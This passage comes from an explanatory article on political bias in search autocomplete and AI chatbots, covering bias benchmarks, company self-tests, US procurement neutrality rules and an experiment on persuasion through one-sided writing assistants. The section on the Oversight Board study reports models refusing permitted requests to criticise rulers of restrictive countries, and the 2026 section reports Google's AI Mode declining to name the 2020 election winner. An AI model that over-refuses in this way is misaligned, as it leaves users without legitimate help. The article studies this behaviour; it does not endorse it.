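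Epstein's estimates of real votes therefore depend heavily on assumptions. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he and his co-authors calculated that biased suggestions and results together could in theory have moved 1.5 to 2 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He was much less cautious in the Senate, where he testified that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to her and that, without monitoring, it could shift 6.4 to 25.5 million in 2024. The experiments show that such influence is possible in principle, but they provide no evidence that Google used it or that it changed any American's vote.

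Independent researchers have mostly discussed Epstein's earlier work on the order of search results. Bonart and colleagues mention a 2017 critique by Zweig, who argued that Epstein had exaggerated the size of the effect and calculated it wrongly. The effect has appeared again in later experiments. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found a 39.0% shift in voting preferences, in a project with 3,600 participants that also tested ways to reduce the effect. Epstein worked on the project with researchers from outside his institute. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the finding to topics other than elections.

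These replications concern search results, and Epstein took part in both. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments on search suggestions. Studies of one-sided writing assistants test a more direct influence, because the suggested text is itself an argument for a position.

### "Hillary Clinton cri"

During the 2016 campaign, people noticed that typing "hillary clinton cri" into Google did not bring up "criminal", while searches about her opponent could bring up "donald trump crimes". Fortune (2016) reports that Google denied changing its suggestions or results to help Clinton or hurt Trump and published an explanation of how autocomplete works.

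Epstein's evidence includes screenshots from 3 August 2016, in which Google's suggestions about Clinton were much less negative than Bing's and Yahoo's. He adds that, according to Google Trends, negative searches about her were common. This is good evidence that Google left out popular negative searches, but weaker evidence that it favoured Clinton, because Google generally filters more than its rivals. In later audits of suggestions about social groups, Yahoo also showed many insults that Google did not.

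Google's rule against attaching disparaging terms to named people could explain why "criminal" was missing for Clinton, but "crimes" appeared for Trump, so the filter would have to have caught one word and missed the other. A few screenshots of the two most famous candidates cannot show whether the filter was biased or just unreliable. To find out, researchers would have needed to type the same list of negative words after the names of many politicians from both parties, on the same days, and compare how many came up.

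A filter that applies the same rules to every candidate can still help one of them. If people search for scandals about one candidate twice as often as about the other, removing all scandal suggestions hides more of what people search for about the first candidate. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether suggestions should reflect searches or treat candidates equally.

Epstein has since set up a system that records what volunteers see on their own computers. By December 2023 it covered more than 13,000 registered voters in all 50 states. This is a better method than collecting screenshots from social media. It could show whether Google treats candidates differently, if the analysis compares equivalent searches and accounts for how often people make them.

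### The attempt on Donald Trump's life

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. About two weeks later, people posted screenshots in which Google did not suggest Trump's name when someone began typing a query about the attempt. Fortune (2024) reports that his son Donald Trump Jr. called this "intentional election interference" to help Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. Google replied that it had taken no "manual action" on these suggestions.

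Google's fullest explanation is a letter to Senator Roger Marshall from one of its vice-presidents, Isakowitz (2024). Google's systems block suggestions about hypothetical violence against current political figures but not historical ones, so the search box could complete a query about the attempt on President Truman's life, which Marshall had asked about. A suggestion about assassinating Trump would have been inappropriate before the shooting on 13 July. Afterwards it referred to a real event, but the filter was out of date and still blocked it. Isakowitz wrote that Google then improved the system as a whole instead of correcting single suggestions by hand.

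Another complaint was that typing "President Donald" did not bring up Trump. Elon Musk called this a search ban. Isakowitz attributed it to a bug that also affected Barack Obama and other former presidents from both parties. Typing "vice president k" brought up nothing, although Harris was vice-president at the time. Since the Democratic candidate was missing too, the omission of Trump was probably not meant to help her.

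When PolitiFact typed "President Donald" into Google's app, the first suggestion was Donald Trump, followed by Donald Duck and Donald Regan, a member of Ronald Reagan's cabinet. Australia's AAP FactCheck also got Trump first when it tried the search on 1 August in a private browser window, as it reported in *Musk's Trump search ban claim misleads*. These searches show that there was no lasting ban, but Google was already making repairs, so they cannot show what users had seen some days earlier.

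VERIFY, a fact-checking service, tested the filter on other politicians. According to 9News, Google did not complete "Biden assassination attempt" or "Harris assassination attempt" even when all but a few letters had been typed. This result fits Google's account of a general rule. But nobody had just shot at Joe Biden or Harris, so few people may have been searching for those phrases, and Google might not have suggested them even without a filter.

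Google's explanation is more convincing here than in 2016 because it accounts for the missing suggestions on both sides, but the evidence for what happened inside the system comes from Google. National Review reports that Representative Jim Jordan asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for more details about the bugs. At a conference in June 2026, the researcher Mykola Makhortykh mentioned Trump's claim that autocomplete had favoured Harris. Bruns (2026) reports in *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election* that Makhortykh said far too little is known about how search engines make their selections.

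The political effect of the gap is also unclear. Epstein's experiments concern negative suggestions, so their results may not apply to a reminder that a candidate survived a shooting, which is more likely to win him sympathy.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the main disputes about Google concerned features other than search suggestions. Ahead of Michigan's Democratic primary for the Senate, the Media Research Center, a conservative group, accused Google News and Apple News of keeping critical stories about one of the candidates, Abdul El-Sayed, out of their top feeds. Google disputed this, according to the title of Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*. In NewsBusters' *Google News Pushes Election Doom as Trump Allies, UK Reform Score Wins*, the group alleged broader election interference,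 based on the share of stories from left-leaning outlets. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), which set out Google's election plans in September, does not mention autocomplete.

In the last week of the campaign, the other side grew suspicious after users found that AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, named Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but would not say who won in 2020, referring them to the official results instead. An editorial writer at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* asked whether Google's AI was trying to win a Republican primary. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Google blamed a "technology gap" and that the problem soon appeared to be fixed.

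Outsiders could narrow down the cause in this case. Molloy (2026) reports in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that journalists got direct answers from AI Mode when they connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada. One journalist in Britain got the answer "Biden" until she switched her connection to the United States. Google's separate Gemini app also named Biden. The refusal was therefore specific to AI Mode in the United States, which suggests a restriction on American election questions rather than a model that lacked the answer. Molloy points out that nobody outside Google can check whether the company meant the restriction to cover a past election.

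## Which side language models take when they write about contested issues

A search suggestion about a politician influences people mainly through the pages it leads to, but an essay or blog post drafted by a language model can itself argue for a side. Developers can make a writing assistant one-sided on purpose. A model may also favor one side without anyone intending it, and then even the company selling the tool may not know.

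### Political questionnaires

Researchers first looked for a political lean in language models by giving them questionnaires designed for people. According to Brookings, an American research institute, a team at the Technical University of Munich had examined ChatGPT's political bias by January 2023, about two months after its launch. Researchers often used the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on left–right and authoritarian–libertarian scales. Respondents rate 62 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

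Chat models often respond to a political statement by describing both sides. The quiz has no score for such a response, so researchers told the models to pick one of the four answers. Forcing a choice can make a slight tendency look like a firm opinion. Suppose a model would write a balanced essay about a wealth tax 80 times in 100, a favourable one 11 times and a hostile one 9 times. If it has to agree or disagree and always gives the likelier answer, it will agree every time.

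In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) point out that models often take a different stance in multiple-choice tests than in open-ended writing. Several of them had shown in 2024 that models' answers to the Political Compass also changed when researchers reworded a statement or changed how they pressed for an answer. Wording probably matters because models learn from text in which supporters and opponents of a policy describe it in different words. A questionnaire with only one wording per issue cannot separate the model's lean from the effect of the wording.

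### How IssueBench tests ordinary writing requests

Röttger and colleagues took 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations with chatbots and picked out about 32,100 in English that concerned politics. They used a program to group these by similarity, then read through the groups and listed 212 issues, from "the legalization of marijuana" to "the Yugoslav Wars".

About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students removed the topic and any opinion from these messages but kept everything else, including the spelling mistakes. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by a blank. This produced 3,916 different templates. Each issue could fill the blank in a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") or a negative one ("capitalism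 being bad"). The full set has 2.49 million prompts, but the researchers used a sample of 1,000 templates, which gave 636,000 prompts. Using 1,000 wordings per issue keeps the result from depending on any single phrasing.

Meta's model Llama-3.1 70B then sorted the texts into six categories: only favourable to the issue, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly unfavourable, only unfavourable, and refusal. Compared with human labels, it often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one.

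Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a consistent stance on an issue if at least half of its texts fell into the same category. This rule probably understates how often models lean. If 45% of a model's texts on an issue were entirely favourable and another 45% were mostly favourable, the model would not count as having a consistent stance, even though 90% of its texts took the same side.

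### Where the models leaned

The researchers tested ten models from six developers, most of them in late 2024 and the rest in July 2025. On neutrally worded issues, every model had a consistent stance at least 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a consistent stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44.

Some of these leanings are welcome, because the list includes 25 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, that few people want a model to write about neutrally. GPT-4o-mini was reliably neutral about the ethics of abortion, but it nearly always wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

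The names of the issues may explain part of this pattern. Four of the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most neutral have "ethics" or "impact" in their names, which encourages a discussion of both sides. The most favourable texts were about issues such as "helping the homeless", which sounds good even without a specific policy. But the names do not fully explain it, because all the models leaned against the death penalty even though that issue was also about ethics.

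People who ask for the other side usually get it. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 issues when told the subject was good, and consistently unfavourable ones on 197 when told it was bad. On many issues, though, it usually added a few unrequested points for the opposite side. The more favourable the models were to an issue by default, the less often they wrote a purely negative text about it on request. An opponent of gender-inclusive language is therefore likely to get a more hedged essay than a supporter would.

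### How similar the models were

To compare two models, Röttger and colleagues took the share of texts that each had in every category and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = *H*((*P* + *Q*) ÷ 2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)) ÷ 2

*P* and *Q* are the two sets of shares, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly the texts are spread over the categories. The result is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that never produce the same category.

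The average divergence between models of different sizes from the same family was less than 0.01, and even between the least similar pair, DeepSeek-v3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it was less than 0.03. Röttger and colleagues call this an extremely high degree of similarity. Two models would have a divergence of 0.029 if one wrote favourably about an issue 60% of the time, the other did so 40% of the time, and both were otherwise neutral. So the models had much the same leanings, but averages this low are still compatible with differences that a regular user might notice.

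In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted IssueBench to 60 issues from American and Chinese news and tested two American and two Chinese models in English and Chinese. The models differed most on Chinese politics. The Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the American models were clearly negative. Qwen and DeepSeek also wrote mostly favourable texts about China's political system. On American governance and foreign policy, a model's country of origin predicted its stance better than the language did.

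### Closer to Democrats than to Republicans

To test whether the models' consistent stances were partisan, Röttger and colleagues compared them with the positions of self-described Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues that also appear on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. They scored the models and both groups of voters on each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favour, which gives a score from −1 to 1. On average, the models' scores were 0.27 away from the Democrats' and 0.77 away from the Republicans', and they were closer to the Democrats' on all but three issues.

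On eight issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. For instance, all of them scored about −0.5 on the death penalty, while Democrats were almost evenly split at −0.04. But voters could only answer yes or no, while a model could also write a neutral text. A model that opposed the death penalty in half its texts and was neutral in the other half would score −0.5, and many people would call it more moderate than a voter who had to say no. The voters were also volunteers, and the 20 issues are not a fair sample of politics because they are ones on which the parties disagree.

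These findings don't show that developers wanted their models to favour Democrats. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model may support same-sex marriage because of OpenAI's guideline to "encourage fairness and kindness", and they cite evidence that training models to be truthful can also shift them left.

### The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that make the models publish their own tests, which usually find less bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings for each topic. The neutral wording on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most heated liberal version calls border policy racist, and the most heated conservative one describes an invasion.

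OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotional questions led to more bias than neutral ones, and heated questions with a liberal slant had the largest effect.

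OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes, homework and code. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how often someone who asks for a political essay gets a biased one.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, instead pairs requests from opposite sides, such as requests to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and for a Republican one. The 1,350 pairs span 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it mentioned opposing views, and whether it refused. Fortune (2025) placed the announcement in the context of the Trump administration's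 campaign against "woke AI".

The two Claude models scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The conditions were not equal, because Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Businesses that build tools on Claude do not have to use that prompt, so an email assistant based on the same model may behave differently.

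A model can score high on this test and still have the leanings found in IssueBench. For example, it could argue equally well for and against a wealth tax on request, but argue for the tax whenever the user doesn't name a side. The tests also score caveats differently. Anthropic counts it as a good sign when an essay acknowledges the other side, but Röttger and colleagues treat this as a mild form of bias when the user has asked for only one side.

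### When a company grades its own model

In both tests, the company wrote the questions, chose the definition of bias and used its own model to grade the answers. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It also had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

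Agreement between graders shows that they apply the instructions consistently, not that they are neutral. If models from different companies lean the same way, as they did in IssueBench, two of them may overlook the same slanted phrase. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders' even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4, a competitor's model, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that had not done what the user asked.

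The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a better check, an independent test from 2026. *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models and sorted the answers into those with only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table shows the results beside those from Anthropic's test of earlier models.

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 |
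|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The four companies in both tests rank in the same order, which suggests that Anthropic did not rig its comparison. But the newspaper's results are much less flattering. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as having conservative principles, gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

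The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer, and only the large gaps mean much. The wording of the questions also helps explain why OpenAI's newer model did so badly after the company had reported progress. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. A "should" question like this calls for a verdict, whereas OpenAI's neutral questions mostly call for an explanation.

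Grok's answers on transgender rights contained only right-leaning arguments, which matches the public position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI intervened on the topic. That is plausible given how far Grok leaned left on other topics, but we can't prove it from the answers alone.

### Models that declined to criticise rulers

A model can also favour one side by refusing to help the other. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether models are as willing to criticise repressive governments as free ones. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, published the study in July 2026.

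The researchers chose five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 they gave ten models seven requests about four targets in each place, such as the king, the king by name, the ruling party and the government. Two of the requests were for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Everything was in English, and they repeated each request five times.

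On average, the models refused 14% of requests to criticize authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones. The table gives the rates the board reports for eight of the models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
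| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's president. It sometimes replied that it did not produce such material about any political leader. The same model scored 94% in Anthropic's test, which mostly concerned American politics and did not cover foreign rulers.

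The requests came from Australia, so the board concludes that models may be extending the reach of repressive laws into free countries. But none of the requests mentioned Australia. The flyer request, for example, began by stating that there was a protest in Thailand, so a model could reasonably treat the user as someone in Thailand who might go to prison. Refusals were more common for flyers than for limericks, which fits this explanation, though the risk of prison is a weaker reason to refuse a limerick.

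Taiwan is another reason to doubt that the laws explain the results. It has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for criticism there, compared with 7.5% in the other permissive places. Perhaps the models avoid subjects that people treat as sensitive, whether or not criticism is illegal. The board says it cannot determine the cause and warns that the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable.

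Three other requests asked for a yes or no answer about the same authorities, and the results again depended heavily on the question. Models refused 41% of these requests in both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of free countries, which looks like a preference for democracy, but they were also more likely to advise against protesting under repressive governments, which seems to point the other way. Their explanations usually cited the danger to protesters, which a yes or no answer alone doesn't show.

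The board did not test other languages. The Associated Press also describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which American researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. The chatbot replied in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, though they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

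### Three standards of neutrality and one blog post

If a user asks for a blog post about reducing carbon emissions without saying which side to take, GPT-4o-mini nearly always writes in favour. Whether this is biased depends on the standard used to judge it.

Anthropic's standard is equal willingness to argue each side. It would judge a model that wrote a post in favour of cutting emissions by whether it would write an equally good post against cutting them for someone who asked, not by the post itself. GPT-4o-mini might fall somewhat short, because models tend to hedge when a request goes against their default. But a model that met the standard perfectly could still write a post favouring cuts for every user who expressed no preference.

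If the standard is public opinion, the post should reflect Americans' disagreement. A purely favourable post does not meet that standard, but it is unclear what should replace it, because the average Democrat and the average Republican would want different posts.

Climate scientists agree that human emissions are warming the planet and that the warming will continue until emissions fall drastically. A post that gave equal space to the claim that emissions are harmless would mislead readers despite being balanced. The Decoder similarly objects that *The Washington Post*'s test sorted answers into left and right even though some right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus.

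But scientists cannot settle how fast to cut emissions or who should pay, because the answers depend on what people value. It therefore makes more sense to apply the standards to each claim than to the whole post. The model should state the cause of warming plainly and present both sides of the dispute over carbon taxes. A post that treats a particular tax as settled science would be slanted even if all its facts were right.

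The death penalty is an easier case to judge. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against it, although Gallup's polls have found majority support among Americans for decades. The models' answers were one-sided, and no expert consensus can establish whether it is right for a state to execute people.

Another approach is to ask users whether a model's answers seem slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. Trust is useful to measure, but users may distrust an accurate answer they dislike.

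### Neutrality rules for AI that the US government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The administration argued that ideological aims built into a model make its answers less accurate, and that the government should not pay for such models. Tests that find a lean to the left give this argument some support, though they do not show that companies deliberately built that lean into their models.

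The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the order into a contract clause. Its March draft required "commercial efforts" to keep systems unbiased and listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden "ideological dogmas". The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

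In June the GSA removed the reference to diversity but made the duty stricter. Contractors would simply have had to "ensure" compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The draft called for a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and banned contractors from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model through its training data, fine-tuning or system prompt (Venable, 2026). Will (2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the draft.

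*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA dropped most of this from the final version. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts or analysis, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. This is close to the standard of expert consensus, whereas the June draft also demanded neutrality between the parties. If a change to a model materially increases its bias, the contractor has seven days to tell the government.

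The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The clause does not cover AI that contractors use only internally. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, and the GSA plans to add it to its main purchasing programme on 6 November. The clause is still a temporary departure from the ordinary regulations, and formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

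Critics were relieved by the changes but not satisfied. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed them as proof of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still put pressure on a company, though the shorter clause gave them less opportunity to do so.

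Their concern is justified because the results of a bias test depend heavily on its design. An official could cite Claude's score of about 95% for even-handedness to support keeping it, or the 43% of answers with only left-leaning arguments to support dropping it.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that sell models to the public after secretly training them to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with the problem the Oversight Board found, which he considers real. The board measured that problem, but the FTC would have to show that a company intended the distortion. The tests described here cannot show intent because they measure only what models write.

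## The 2023 experiment with a one-sided writing assistant

A language model that favors one side of an issue may also influence the people who write with it. The keyboard experiment with restaurant reviews found good evidence of a change in people's writing but not in their opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested for both effects using a public issue.

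The researchers use the term "latent persuasion" for the influence a language model has when it generates some views more often than others. Those views then take less effort to express, so users come to express and hold them more often. Unlike ordinary persuasion, this doesn't require anyone to compose a message to convince an audience. The idea extends research on defaults, which shows that people tend to take the most convenient option. Anyone can see a default such as a ticked box on a form, but a model's users and even its developers may not notice its slant.

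### A post about social media, with and without help

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion and wrote a reply of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers chose this question because it matters politically but few people have entrenched views on it. They randomly assigned 507 people to write without help, 508 to write with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media (the positive assistant) and 491 to write with one whose suggestions criticised it (the critical assistant).

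When a participant stopped typing for 0.75 seconds, the editor requested a continuation from GPT-3. About 1.5 seconds after the pause started, grey text began to appear letter by letter at an uneven pace, as if someone were typing. Each suggestion was at least two sentences long. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or carry on typing.

To make the suggestions one-sided, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, asking the model to explain why social media was good, or bad, for society. But when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions also favored that side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

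Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistants suggested took the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model only finished a sentence that the participant had begun, 62% took the intended side and 19% were balanced. The drop makes sense, since a sentence that begins "Social media harms teenagers because" is hard to finish with praise for social media.

The raters, 500 other people from Prolific, also labelled each sentence in the finished posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. After writing their posts, participants answered a survey whose main question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers separated this question from the writing task so that participants would be less likely to connect the two.

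### Larger effects on the posts than on opinions

People without an assistant were slightly critical of social media, arguing that it was bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those with the positive assistant were 2.04 times as likely as this group to argue that it was good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it was bad.

These multiples come from a logistic regression, so they compare odds, not percentages. If 28% of sentences are favourable, the odds are 28 to 72, and doubling them gives 56 to 72, or about 44%. The same calculation raises the critical share from 38% to about 55%. Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). Each assistant moved the average score by about 0.29 toward the view it favoured, an effect size *d* of 0.5.

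In the survey, 45% of the people who had used the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). Measured in standard deviations, both assistants shifted people's opinions less than half as much as they shifted the views expressed in the posts.

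The survey also included questions about friendships, mental health, false information and regulation. The published results cover only the general question, so it is unclear whether participants changed their minds about any particular benefit or harm.

### What an effect of 0.2 means

A *d* of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person from the positive assistant's group would have a more favourable opinion of social media than a randomly chosen person from the group without an assistant about 56% of the time. If the assistant had no effect, the figure would be 50%. An observer could not tell from most people's opinions whether they had used the assistant.

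The same result sounds more impressive when stated as ten more people in every hundred saying "good". With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 percentage points.

Lovakov and Agadullina (2021), in *Empirically derived guidelines for effect size interpretation in social psychology*, collected 6,447 effects from 134 meta-analyses and found that a quarter were below 0.15 and half below 0.36. The assistants' effects on opinion are thus below the median but fairly ordinary for the field. Such a ranking shows how common an effect is, but according to *Benchmarks*, an online guide to effect sizes, it does not show how much the effect matters in a particular case.

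*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that an effect of about this size (a correlation of 0.10) is small for a single event but may have larger consequences in the long run. The long-run consequences here depend on whether the shifts add up over many sessions or fade between them. Jakesch and colleagues tested one session and thought the change in their participants was probably temporary.

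The researchers also expected most real assistants to be less one-sided than theirs. That is probably true for most issues, but not all. GPT-4o-mini, for example, wrote almost uniformly favourable texts about reducing carbon emissions.

### Prior opinions, recalled afterwards

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask participants what they had thought about social media before the writing task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it.

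The assistants shifted even this answer by 14% of its standard deviation. Some people apparently remembered always having agreed with the assistant. The groups might also have differed slightly from the start, though chance would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of 500.

This matters little for the main results, since random assignment should give each group much the same mix of opinions. It matters more for any analysis that compares participants who agreed with the assistant to those who disagreed. For example, someone who disliked social media might accept many favourable suggestions, be persuaded by them, and then recall having always liked social media. The analysis would count that person as having agreed with the assistant from the start. Jakesch and colleagues report that people accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their opinion, and cases like this would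 exaggerate that pattern.

### Accepting suggestions to save effort

The simplest explanation for the one-sided posts is that participants accepted suggestions to finish sooner. They received $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so they had little reason to spend longer on it.

Based on the logs, participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences by themselves, wrote 25% together with the assistant and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About one in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant.

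Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts. Among people who finished in under 160 seconds, each assistant moved the average sentence score by 0.38, compared with 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude from the second figure that convenience cannot explain the whole effect. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because accepting suggestions helps people finish quickly, and slow writers can also accept some suggestions out of laziness.

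The survey is better evidence against this explanation, because nobody could save time there by agreeing with the assistant. The attitudes of people who accepted no suggestions are an even more direct test. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that these attitudes also shifted in follow-up experiments on more issues, published in 2026.

### New arguments and a knowledgeable assistant

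The suggestions may have influenced participants by raising good points they had not considered, but Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect. If arguments had gradually convinced people, the posts should have become more one-sided as they went on, but the groups' posts already differed in the first sentence. Posts in all three groups tended to start with the benefits of social media and end with the harms, and the assistants made them more positive or more negative throughout.

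This reasoning is incomplete because a suggestion containing an argument could appear before a participant had finished the first sentence. In addition, the sentence scores measure what participants wrote, which can change immediately even if their opinions change slowly.

Jakesch and colleagues add that participants were mostly unaware of the slant, which suggests that they did not consciously weigh the arguments. But people can learn something true about cyberbullying from the suggestions without noticing that the benefits of social media are never mentioned. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of writing with them, the experiment would have needed another group that only read the arguments.

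Participants may also have deferred to the assistant as an expert. When it supported their recalled opinion, 84% said it was knowledgeable, and even when it contradicted them, only 15% said it was not knowledgeable. However, the researchers had presented it as a tool, not a character, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

### Guessing what the researchers wanted

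People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was about, most thought it was about opinions of social media or the use of writing assistants. Only about 14% mentioned that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

Those 14% could not easily have produced the ten-point difference in the survey. If they were like everyone else, about a third of them would have called social media good anyway. Even if the rest of the 14% had changed their answers to please the researchers, the share calling it good would have risen by only about nine points. Other participants may have guessed the purpose without saying so, but it is unlikely that enough of them did and that they all changed their answers too.

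Most participants also failed to notice that the assistant was one-sided, which they would have had to notice in order to comply. Among those whose recalled opinion matched the assistant's, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced.

Participants were also poor at judging the assistant's effect on them. About 34% of those who agreed with it said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not agree. So it is hard to rely on users to report a slanted writing tool, because people who are more likely to accept its text are also less likely to notice a problem with it.

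### Persuading oneself by writing

Jakesch and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant changed people's behaviour, which then changed their opinions. According to self-perception theory, people without firm views work out what they think partly by looking at their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences in praise of social media may conclude that they like it. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts a similar change in people with firm views, because writing against their own opinion makes them uncomfortable and changing the opinion relieves the discomfort.

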